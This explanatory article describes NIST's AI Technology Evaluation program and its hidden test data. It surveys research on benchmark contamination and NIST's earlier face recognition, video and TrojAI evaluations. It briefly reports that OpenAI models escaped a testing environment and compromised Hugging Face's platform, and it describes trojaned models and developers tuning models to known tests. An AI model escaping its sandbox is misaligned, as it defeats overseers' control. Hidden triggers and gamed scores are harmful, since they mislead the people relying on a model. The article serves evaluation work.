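# The NIST AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) and Its Hidden Test Data

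## What NIST launched in July 2026

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a voluntary program in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs AI models on test data that their developers do not have, scores the answers and publishes the results. NIST opened it in July 2026 with three tests of image analysis. Models read measurements of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons) in one test, check genetic variants against pictures of DNA sequencing data in another, and look for public safety events in video frames in the third. NIST withholds the data because a model can score well from memory if its training data included the test's questions.

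### The agency and the division

NIST is a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency" that supports American industry through measurement science, standards and technology. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to *NIST*, a profile by the engineering association IEEE. It does not enforce standards. Developers do not have to submit models to AITE, and NIST cannot keep a low-scoring model off the market.

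The program is part of the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, one of six technical divisions in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division Staff* lists Mark Przybocki as division chief and acting deputy chief.

The Technology Test and Evaluation Division is almost certainly the former Information Access Division under a new name, though the evidence is indirect. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory* (2024), an organization chart from April 2024, lists Przybocki as chief of the Information Access Division, and the division secretary is also the same person. The mission statement in NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division* is identical to the one under the old name in NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory Divisions*. The web address of the new division's page still contains the old abbreviation, "iad". If the two are the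 same division, the name changed between April 2024 and July 2026.

The old division had run technology evaluations for decades, in speech, translation, text search and biometrics. The National Academies' *Information Access Division* (2021) credited one of the division's groups with an "excellent reputation for statistical rigor" and listed a Sequestered Data Testing Laboratory among its facilities. It also noted that leaderboards were spreading in vision and language research, and suggested that the division consider more support for ongoing assessment. AITE fits that suggestion well because NIST plans to take submissions continuously and keep a public leaderboard.

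Some of the staff working on the first tests came from other parts of the laboratory. Jim Golden, the "task champion" (NIST's term for the person in charge) of the public safety test, already worked in the Information Access Division in 2024. Justyna Zwolak, one of four champions of the quantum dot test, was then in the mathematics division. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division now has its own team for automating quantum devices.

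### The launch and its purposes

Most of the preparation was finished well before the announcement. NIST dates the data for all three tests to April 2026, and the one model with published scores has a submission date of May 1. The test specifications followed on May 28 and 29. NIST issued a two-page road map on July 24 (NIST, 2026) and announced the program on July 27 (NIST, 2026). According to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period begins in August.

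AITE launched in July 2026 with what NIST's road map describes as "three tests and results from a single model". The quantum dot test has 641 images, the genome test 10,000, and the public safety test 3,000 sets of three frames. The model is called Example Model 1, and NIST's *AITE Overview* identifies it only as an open-source model released in fall 2025. It was still the only entry in NIST's *AITE Test Results* in August 2026. NIST aims to cover on the order of hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, and plans to get there in four phases.

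One of NIST's three stated purposes for the effort is to host tests as a neutral third party. Developers usually publish scores for their own models and may choose the prompts and scoring rules, so two companies' scores may not be comparable. AITE tests every model on the same data with the same metric, and the organization that scores them does not sell models.

NIST also wants to use unreleased data, for two separate reasons. It wants to keep test questions out of training data, and some owners do not want to make their data public. A hospital, for example, might want to use AITE to learn how well current models read its scans without posting the scans online.

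The remaining purpose is to measure the state of the art across many tasks and domains. AITE had not done this at its launch, because the scores of one model, already most of a year old, are not enough to establish how good the best models are. The scores do show that the evaluation process works from image to published score, and they give later entrants a baseline to beat.

### Terms used in the tests

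Most of the vocabulary comes from statistics and machine learning, and one example can illustrate nearly all of it. Suppose a city wants a model that looks at street-camera images and reports fires. Its engineers collect 1,000 images, record whether each one shows a fire, and ask each candidate model the same question about every image. They have made a **benchmark**, a fixed set of questions with known answers used to score and compare models. The well-known benchmarks for language models work the same way. AI 800-3, a NIST report on the statistics of such tests, analyzes the results of 22 models on three of these benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences.

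Each image, together with the question and the model's answer, is one **trial**. The engineers' note "fire" or "no fire" is the **reference label**, the answer that the tester treats as correct. A label can be wrong, for example if an annotator overlooks smoke, and the tester then marks a correct answer wrong. Testers therefore take care with labels. For the quantum dot images, an algorithm computed the labels and four experts independently inspected the labeled diagrams, according to NIST's specification (2026).

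**Training data** are the examples a model learns from, and **test data** are the examples used to measure what it has learned. The two should not overlap. Suppose a model classifies 70% of unfamiliar images correctly, but 200 of the city's 1,000 test images were in its training data and it has memorized their answers. It will get those 200 right, along with 560 of the other 800, for a score of 76%. The extra six points come from **contamination**, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data, and the model will be no better at finding fires in next week's footage.

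The city can guard against this by keeping its images private. They are then **blind data**, meaning that the developers know the task but do not have the test images. AITE's tests are blind in this sense, although NIST discloses much else about them. In the specification for the public safety test, NIST (2026) gives the question, the scoring formula and the number of images, and discloses that the videos show actors following scripts, filmed mostly from far away.

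If the city sends its images to a developer's servers to test a model, the developer could keep copies, and the images would work as a blind test only once. A **sequestered environment** avoids this because the tester stores the hidden images and runs the model on computers it controls. The developer receives a score but never handles the images.

All three AITE tests are for **vision language models** (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Given a camera frame and the question "Is there a fire?", a VLM might reply "yes". A VLM takes its instructions from the prompt, so NIST could test a single model on quantum physics, genomics and emergency footage, whereas an older kind of image classifier would need separate training for each task.

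#### Misses and false alarms

A model that looks for something can fail in two ways. It can overlook a fire, which is a **miss**, or report one where there is none, which is a **false alarm**. (Statisticians speak of Type II and Type I errors, and NIST uses those terms too.) Suppose that 100 of the city's images show a fire and 900 do not. The model overlooks 10 of the fires and raises 45 alarms over harmless scenes:

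- Miss rate: 10 / 100 = 10%
- False alarm rate: 45 / 900 = 5%

The miss rate is the share of the 100 images with a fire that the model misses, and the false alarm rate is the share of the 900 images without a fire that it flags. Testers keep the rates separate because a useless model can still get a high percentage of answers right. A model that always answers "no fire" would be right on 90% of the 1,000 images, but its miss rate would be 100%.

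The tester decides what counts as the target to detect. In the genome test, NIST (2026) treats an error in a list of variants as the target, so a miss occurs when the model approves a list that contains an error. The quantum dot test has no misses or false alarms, because the model answers with three probabilities and NIST scores how far they lie from the label.

#### How a bootstrap interval is made

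The 10% miss rate comes from only 100 images of fires. The same model might have missed 7% or 13% of another hundred. NIST therefore prints a **95% interval** beside each score to show how much uncertainty comes from the limited number of trials. Example Model 1, for instance, scored 0.27 on the quantum dots, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.30.

NIST obtains these intervals by **bootstrapping**, a method from the statistician Bradley Efron, whose paper all three specifications cite. Bootstrapping imitates the collection of new test sets by drawing again and again from the existing one. For the city's benchmark it would go like this:

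1. Draw a trial at random from the 1,000, note it and put it back. Do this 1,000 times. Some trials will turn up twice or more, and about 37% will not turn up at all.
2. Compute the miss rate and the false alarm rate on this resample, as if it were a fresh test.
3. Repeat many times. NIST's *Bootstrap Plot*, a page of its statistics handbook, has 500 to 1,000 repetitions as typical.
4. Put the resulting scores in order and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. With 1,000 resamples that means 25 scores at either end. The range of those left is the 95% interval.

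The model does not have to run again, because its answers to the original trials are saved and only the scoring changes. In the example, the interval would run from about 4% to 16% for the miss rate and from about 3.6% to 6.4% for the false alarm rate. The false alarm interval is much narrower because it is based on 900 images instead of 100. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the city would need four times as many images of fires to halve the uncertainty in its miss rate.

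Cutting off the ends is the simplest of several versions of the method. In the specifications, NIST commits only to "bootstrapping methods", without giving the number of resamples or the version. Such an interval also covers only random sampling error. If the annotators mislabeled the images, or if the city's cameras record scenes quite unlike those in the test, the error can be far larger than the printed range.

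### Performance and safety

Some of the first press coverage described AITE's purpose differently. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, an article for the trade site Nextgov that Defense One also ran, Kelley (2026) called AITE "a voluntary testing vehicle focused on AI model safety analysis". She presented it as the latest step in the Trump administration's effort to advance model safety through voluntary submissions. She also connected it with May 2026 agreements under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

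That description is wrong. A safety evaluation of an AI model normally examines what harm the model could do, such as helping someone build a weapon or acting against its operator's instructions. AITE's tests measure how often, or by how much, a model misreads an image. NIST's road map never uses the word "safety". The announcement uses it only in the phrase "public safety", the subject of one test, which NIST's *FAQs* list as "Video Events".

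The confusion is understandable, because AITE and the May agreements are both voluntary and both belong to the Commerce Department. Kelley also wrote that the isolated testbed would let researchers "safely evaluate" models, which suggests that she thought the isolation was a precaution against the models. NIST says its purpose is to reduce the risk that test data end up in training data. The rest of her article describes the blind data and the three image tasks correctly.

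Other accounts stayed closer to NIST's own. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), from the standards organization ANSI, referred to "assessing AI model performance". PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* presented the launch alongside reports that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and compromised the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident strengthened calls for independent testing, but none of AITE's three tests would reveal a tendency to escape, because in them a model only looks at pictures and answers a question.

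Accuracy can become a safety matter once people rely on a model. A dispatcher who watches only the footage a model flags will not see an emergency the model missed. The public safety test measures how often a model misses emergencies in NIST's scripted videos, but not whether the model would be dangerous in any other way.

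## How test questions leak into training

Developers train language models on web text collected by automated programs, and there is too much of it for anyone to read through. Benchmark authors usually publish their questions and answers so that other researchers can use them, and the programs can collect these too. Contamination therefore requires no intent to cheat, and it also happens to developers who try to prevent it.

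### Copies on the open web

Test questions leak most simply when they are copied into the training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks spread quickly across repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, so a developer who blocks the original file may still collect the copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, as well as deliberate inclusion by people who want to rank higher on a leaderboard.

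Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, was accidentally trained on test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team had filtered its data to remove test items and had reported ZebraLogic scores. It has since fixed the error.

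Some benchmarks use material that was public from the start. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Each gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks it to repair the code. The reports and the human repairs come from public repositories that many developers use to train models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some tasks.

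A model can also benefit from text that never mentions the benchmark. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning dated the parameter to around version 4.1 of the software, information found in the public release notes.

OpenAI published examples of the exposure but did not estimate how many points it added to scores. It also dropped the benchmark because of flawed tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are also broken.

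### Paraphrases and synthetic data

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for shared strings of text. GPT-3's filter, for example, searched for matching runs of 13 words. A paraphrase or translation shares few such runs with the original. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which rewritten test items passed through such filters and still led to overfitting.

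To measure how common such items are, Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. Software selected the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they matched. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of those from the programming contest site CodeForces. The team then tested filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo developers had described. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

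The MBPP figure sounds worse than it is, because some overlap would occur even if no one had copied the benchmark. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will contain. Still, a model that has seen the function many times does not have to work out how to write it.

Synthetic data can also carry test questions into training. Developers now use language models to write part of their training material, often by rephrasing existing text on a large scale. If that text includes a test item, the output will include a paraphrase of it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also mentions distilled samples, which are answers that one model produces to train another. A developer whose own data are clean can inherit test answers from somebody else's model through these samples.

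### Tuning toward a known test

Owners of closed models can keep the prompts they receive during testing. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, has sent them many prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. The prompts are useful because some recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

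A developer can benefit from such data without having the exact questions. The same researchers trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They had a language model compare each version's answers to 500 Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. As a check, they also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

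| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion, because a model could get better at conversation without learning more about the subjects MMLU covers, such as chemistry. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena.

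More recent evidence comes from coding agents. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing coding benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with developers having tuned their models to the original tasks, although the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

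### How researchers detect contamination

**Text overlap.** The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data for pieces of the test. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most companies keep their training data secret. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports such a search by Meta on its own model. Meta counted a test item as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token runs that also occurred in the training data (a token is a word or part of a word). The search flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, yet the contamination had virtually no effect on the score. On MMLU-Pro, it flagged so much that Meta could not estimate an effect. Overlap searches flag a good deal of harmless text, and they also miss paraphrases.

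**Completion from memory.** Outsiders can instead give a model the start of a test item and see whether it supplies the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. One problem contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." A model that completes "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age" has very likely seen the problem before.

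In a harder test, Qin and colleagues gave four base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test that had not been in its input, along with the correct answers. Over many such runs, it reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in one case including a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval.

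The team then marked every reproduced item as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last among the four models, while the other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is probably much too harsh, because it assumes ERNIE could not have solved any of those items without having memorized them. On GSM8K, the correction lowered ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE had not reproduced 19.9% of the questions, and it got about 86% of those right (17.2 / 19.9), compared with 92% of the ones it had reproduced. Either memorization added only a few points, or ERNIE had also memorized many questions that it did not reproduce. A completion test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to reproduce it.

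Another approach compares a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, mentions tests on competition problems published after the cutoff. A sharp drop in scores on the newer problems suggests that the model had seen the older ones, but it could also mean that the newer problems are harder. The method depends on the developer giving an accurate cutoff date. Problems also have to be replaced over time, since they may end up in the training data of later models.

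Testers can remove most or all of the difference in difficulty by writing a new test to match the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new test was no harder for people.

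Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the twin test, and models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Their training data may still have contained test questions, because a model that can solve any grade school problem will score equally well on both tests. Zhang and colleagues favored this explanation, partly because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap.

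Later work has interpreted these gaps more cautiously. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a model could score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K because it memorized GSM8K questions, because the two tests are imperfectly matched, or because it adapted to GSM8K's surface conventions. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

### How much exposure changes a score

To measure the effect directly, researchers contaminate a model on purpose and compare it with a clean one. The results vary enormously.

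Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on data that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the models' scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had learned to reproduce particular solutions without getting better at mathematics.

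Singh's LeakScale experiment gave a different result. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each of which depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out, namely which of four values belonged to a certain key. He trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Versions without the relevant fact scored about 25%, the level of chance. Seeing the fact in training raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and most of the gain remained when he reworded the tasks. The result probably differs from the one for MATH because of what the models memorized. A reworded task keeps the link between key and value, but a new version of a mathematics problem no longer matches the memorized text.

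Training on test questions can also raise a model's scores on questions it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues took 125 items from MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, and mixed 500 paraphrases of them into a training set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 items than versions trained on clean data, without the paraphrases. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse during training. With ZebraLogic, paraphrases had almost no effect, and one way of rewriting the puzzles lowered the score by more than 8 points.

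The timing of a leak also matters. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that models lose most of the advantage if they continue training on fresh data. Four copies of test questions raised the scores of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also observed forgetting, but with 144 copies the effect was still statistically significant at the end of training.

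Contamination late in training has less time to fade. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on three copies of six benchmarks and 10,000 clean examples averaged 53.3%, while a version trained only on clean data averaged 42.5%. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics contest and zero on another. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

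A tester therefore cannot correct a contaminated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### What hiding the data blocks

AITE tries to prevent leaks by keeping its test data hidden. People cannot post, translate or paraphrase data they do not have, and developers cannot generate synthetic variants of it. This protection depends on whether the data was exposed before it reached NIST, so NIST asks data providers for original datasets that are "inaccessible to others". The protection is weaker if a hidden test draws on public source material.

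The data also have to be hidden from anyone who might train a model on them, not just from the model taking the test. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, hides its grading tests from the agent, but its makers host the dataset online. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, it gave all four ranges that the grading tests check. An automatic judge found signs of such hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

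When a model runs in NIST's sequestered environment, its owner can't see the test prompts. Developers can still tune a model toward the test, because NIST publishes each test's task and metric, and repeated submissions could give them further hints. For example, a company could film staged emergencies and train a model on them to raise its score on the public safety test. That model might be useful to a dispatch center, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it reads other kinds of images.

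## Earlier NIST tests on hidden data

AITE follows a method NIST has used for years, in which developers submit software and NIST runs it on data the developers have not seen. By its own count, NIST has run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems. It calls AITE the latest in its Information Technology Laboratory's portfolio.

Three of the older programs illustrate the method. The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) compares software that matches photos of faces. Activities in Extended Video (ActEV) tests software that looks for events in surveillance footage, such as a person opening a car trunk. TrojAI tests detectors for trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in an AI model.

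| Program | What developers submit | Where the software runs | What stays hidden | What NIST publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRVT | Compiled software | NIST computers | Photos and identities | Error rates and speed, with developers' names |
| ActEV, sequestered | A runnable system | NIST computers | Videos and labels | Leaderboard scores |
| ActEV, self-reported | A file of detected events | Participants' computers | Labels only | Leaderboard scores |
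| TrojAI | A packaged detector | NIST computers | Test models and their labels | Leaderboard scores |

### How NIST tests face recognition

FRVT started in 2000 and at first ran every two to four years, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Since 2017 developers have been able to enter at any time. NIST later divided the program into two tracks, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) took over the matching tests, and the second track covers other face image analysis, such as checking photo quality.

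The matching tests have two forms. In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In a one-to-many test, it searches a database for the person in a photo. A visa office might do this to check whether an applicant has already applied under another name.

To enter, a developer adapts its code to an interface that NIST has published, compiles it, encrypts it and sends it in with a signed agreement. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) committed the agency to protecting the software as proprietary information. It also ruled out anonymous entries and allowed NIST to publish all results under the developer's name. A developer could withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST received its software, so it could not suppress a bad score by withdrawing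 after the test.

NIST first runs the software on a few validation images and checks that the output is identical to the developer's. It then runs the real test on its own Linux computers. Under the rules in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019), the software may not contact a server or adapt itself to the test photos. If NIST catches the software trying to open a connection, it stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports. Developers may enter only once every four months, partly because more frequent scores would help them tune their software to the test data.

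The hidden photos include police mugshots, visa photos, webcam images and selfies. They also include images of child exploitation, which investigators need to search. Developers in most countries cannot legally possess such images, so any test that uses them must run on someone else's computers. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, told Route Fifty that sequestered images were "the gold standard" because they reduce the opportunities to cheat.

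### Two designs within ActEV

NIST's 2018–2019 evaluation plan for ActEV included both hidden test data and data that participants could download, which allows a direct comparison between the two. In the self-reported evaluation, a team ran its software on its own computers and uploaded a list of the events it detected. In the sequestered evaluation, the team sent NIST a ready-to-run system, and NIST ran it. The first round required only the self-reported evaluation, while the second required both. In the second round, two of the three video collections in the sequestered evaluation were also in the self-reported one.

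The two designs later became separate leaderboards. NIST ran a Sequestered Data Leaderboard in 2021, and its self-reported leaderboard was still taking entries in 2024. Under NIST's plan for the self-reported leaderboard, participants downloaded 16 hours of video of actors at a training center and searched it for 20 kinds of activity. They promised not to watch the footage to find the answers, but NIST had little way to check this because they worked on their own computers. Each participant could submit up to two results a day and 50 in all. The test videos were the same ones used in NIST's 2022 challenges, so returning teams had already had them for two years.

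Even a team that keeps its promise can gain from so many attempts. Suppose it submits 50 equally good versions of a system, and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best score will be about 2.2 points too high. FRVT allows one entry every four months, or three a year, and the best of three would be only about 0.8 points too high. Running the software at NIST does not remove this effect, so a sequestered test also needs a limit on entries.

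The two plans contain rules but no results, so they don't show whether self-reporting raised scores. If NIST had published each team's scores under both designs, the difference on the shared videos would have indicated how much access to the test data raises scores. Self-reporting is easier for NIST because it doesn't have to install anyone's software or provide the computing power.

### Hidden models in TrojAI

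TrojAI used the sequestered design with an unusual kind of test item: AI models, some clean and some with a trojan. A model with a trojan behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. For example, it might recognize every stop sign correctly except those with a certain sticker, which it reads as speed limit signs. Teams sent trojan detectors to NIST, which ran each one on the hidden models. For each model, the detector had to estimate the probability that the model contained a trojan.

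Here the test data were AI models, and secrecy mattered for the same reason as with photos. A team that had the test models could have built a detector for quirks in the way NIST made the trojans, and that detector would have been of little use against trojans made by anyone else.

### Falling error rates

Face recognition has the longest record of the three programs. NIST keeps its photos, which has let it run old tests on new software several times.

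| Test | Year | Misses by the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Match two visa photos, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% | 2002 | 20% |
| | 2006 | 2.6% |
| | 2010 | 0.3% |
| Find a person among 1.6 million in a mugshot database | 2013 | 4.1% |
| | 2018 | 0.23% |

The visa figures come from *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011). The test used the same database in all three years. A miss is a failure to match two photos of the same person, and a false alarm is a match between photos of two different people. The best miss rate fell by a factor of about 67 in eight years.

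The mugshot figures come from *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), which reports an exact repeat of the 2013 test. A miss means that the right person was not at the top of the list of candidates. The best algorithm of 2018 found about 95% of the people that the best algorithm of 2013 had missed.

Older results are even worse, though they come from different photos. In 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency tested a single algorithm, which missed 79 of every 100 matches at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, according to *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007). By 1997, the figure had fallen to 54.

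Accuracy has continued to improve since 2018. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of searches in a mugshot test with 12 million people in February 2023. Mid-ranked algorithms are now accurate too, including one described in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1* that ranked 112th among more than 350 on photos from border crossings. It missed about 1.1% of matches at a false alarm rate of one in a million, a thousand times stricter than the rate in the visa test.

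Errors in the labels have begun to limit what the test can measure about the best algorithms. The best algorithms of 2018 almost always had the right person among their first 50 candidates. Grother and colleagues estimated that the remaining failures were about as common as clerical errors that had attached the wrong identity to a photo. When failures are that rare, a tester cannot tell which algorithm is better without first correcting the labels.

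### What vendors had little reason to publish

In 2018, Microsoft's best algorithm put the wrong person first in 0.45% of searches among 12 million people. That figure is useful when a detective will review the candidates. A system that raises alarms automatically has to ignore weak matches to avoid flagging people who are not in the database. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database produced a false alarm, the same algorithm missed 15.8% of the people who were in it. Algorithms from two other developers did better under this condition.

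NIST also found that miss rates in a single scenario ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, depending on the vendor. Grother and colleagues wrote that some algorithms "should not be deployed". *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the differences between vendors have since become smaller, at least among the leaders.

The best-known finding is that error rates vary with race, sex and age. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. False alarm rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On photos from applications for immigration benefits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms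 developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. Miss rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

Researchers and journalists had already raised the subject, but much of the debate rested on two studies of software that guesses a person's gender, which works differently from face recognition. No vendor could have made NIST's comparison alone, because it required competitors' software and the government's visa and border photos. The comparison was also useful to buyers, since some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false alarms between groups.

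### What the tests caused

These results show that face recognition improved, but they don't show that NIST's tests caused the improvement, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the tests.

Brian Martin, a research director at Idemia, told Route Fifty that the technology probably would not have advanced as far without NIST's tests, because they made companies compete. Idemia took part in the tests, so Martin was well placed to see their effect but was not neutral. *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, published by Biometric Update, reports that a NIST evaluation is expected for many public and private contracts and explicitly required for some. Companies therefore have a reason to compete, since a poor score can lose them business. In 2018 NIST also sent developers technical feedback after each phase, which they could use to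 improve their algorithms.

The timing of the gains is evidence that the tests were not their main cause. NIST tested one-to-many search in 2010, 2013 and 2018. Between 2010 and 2013, the Japanese company NEC reduced its misses by at most 30%, and the other active developers reduced theirs by around 10%. Between 2013 and 2018, the best miss rate fell by a factor of almost 20. NIST was testing throughout, so testing alone cannot explain why progress sped up. Grother and colleagues attribute the later gains to deep convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning model for images, which replaced the older methods.

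Much of the research on these networks used public benchmarks such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photos. NIST launched the 2018 test after the new methods existed, to measure what they could do. The test might have hastened their spread by showing companies with older software how far behind they were. It also drew attention to searching huge databases while raising very few false alarms, which the public benchmarks had largely neglected.

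The steep gains before 2010 also do not clearly show that hidden test data helped, because the tests were used together with open data and nobody has separated their effects. Jonathon Phillips, who managed the government's tests in those years, described an approach in which the government sets a goal and gives developers as much information as possible.

The tests did give the public the information. Buyers could compare vendors on photos like their own and learn that software from before 2014 was obsolete. But publication did not fix every problem it exposed. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic disparities remained in the one-to-one results of September 2026, nearly seven years after NIST's report on them.

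### From single tasks to general models

The laboratory had begun evaluating generative AI before AITE. NIST (2026) described two of its programs in a March presentation. GenAI supports evaluations of systems that generate text, images, video and code, and also covers deepfakes. ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, gives organizations resources to evaluate their own systems and judge the good and bad effects of deploying them. ARIA is therefore broader in scope than AITE, which measures how accurately a model performs a given task.

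AITE can test one model on many unrelated tasks, including ones that outsiders contribute, whereas FRVT can rank hundreds of algorithms but only on faces.

NIST says any model that fits AITE's interface and evaluation criteria can enter. The face recognition program, by contrast, has since October 2026 required newcomers to its one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

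Testing general models also changes what a score measures. In FRVT, companies built their software for face recognition and adapted it to NIST's interface before submitting it. In AITE, NIST writes the prompt for a model whose developer may never have intended it for work on quantum dots. A low score may therefore partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which was not a problem in FRVT.

### What may not carry over

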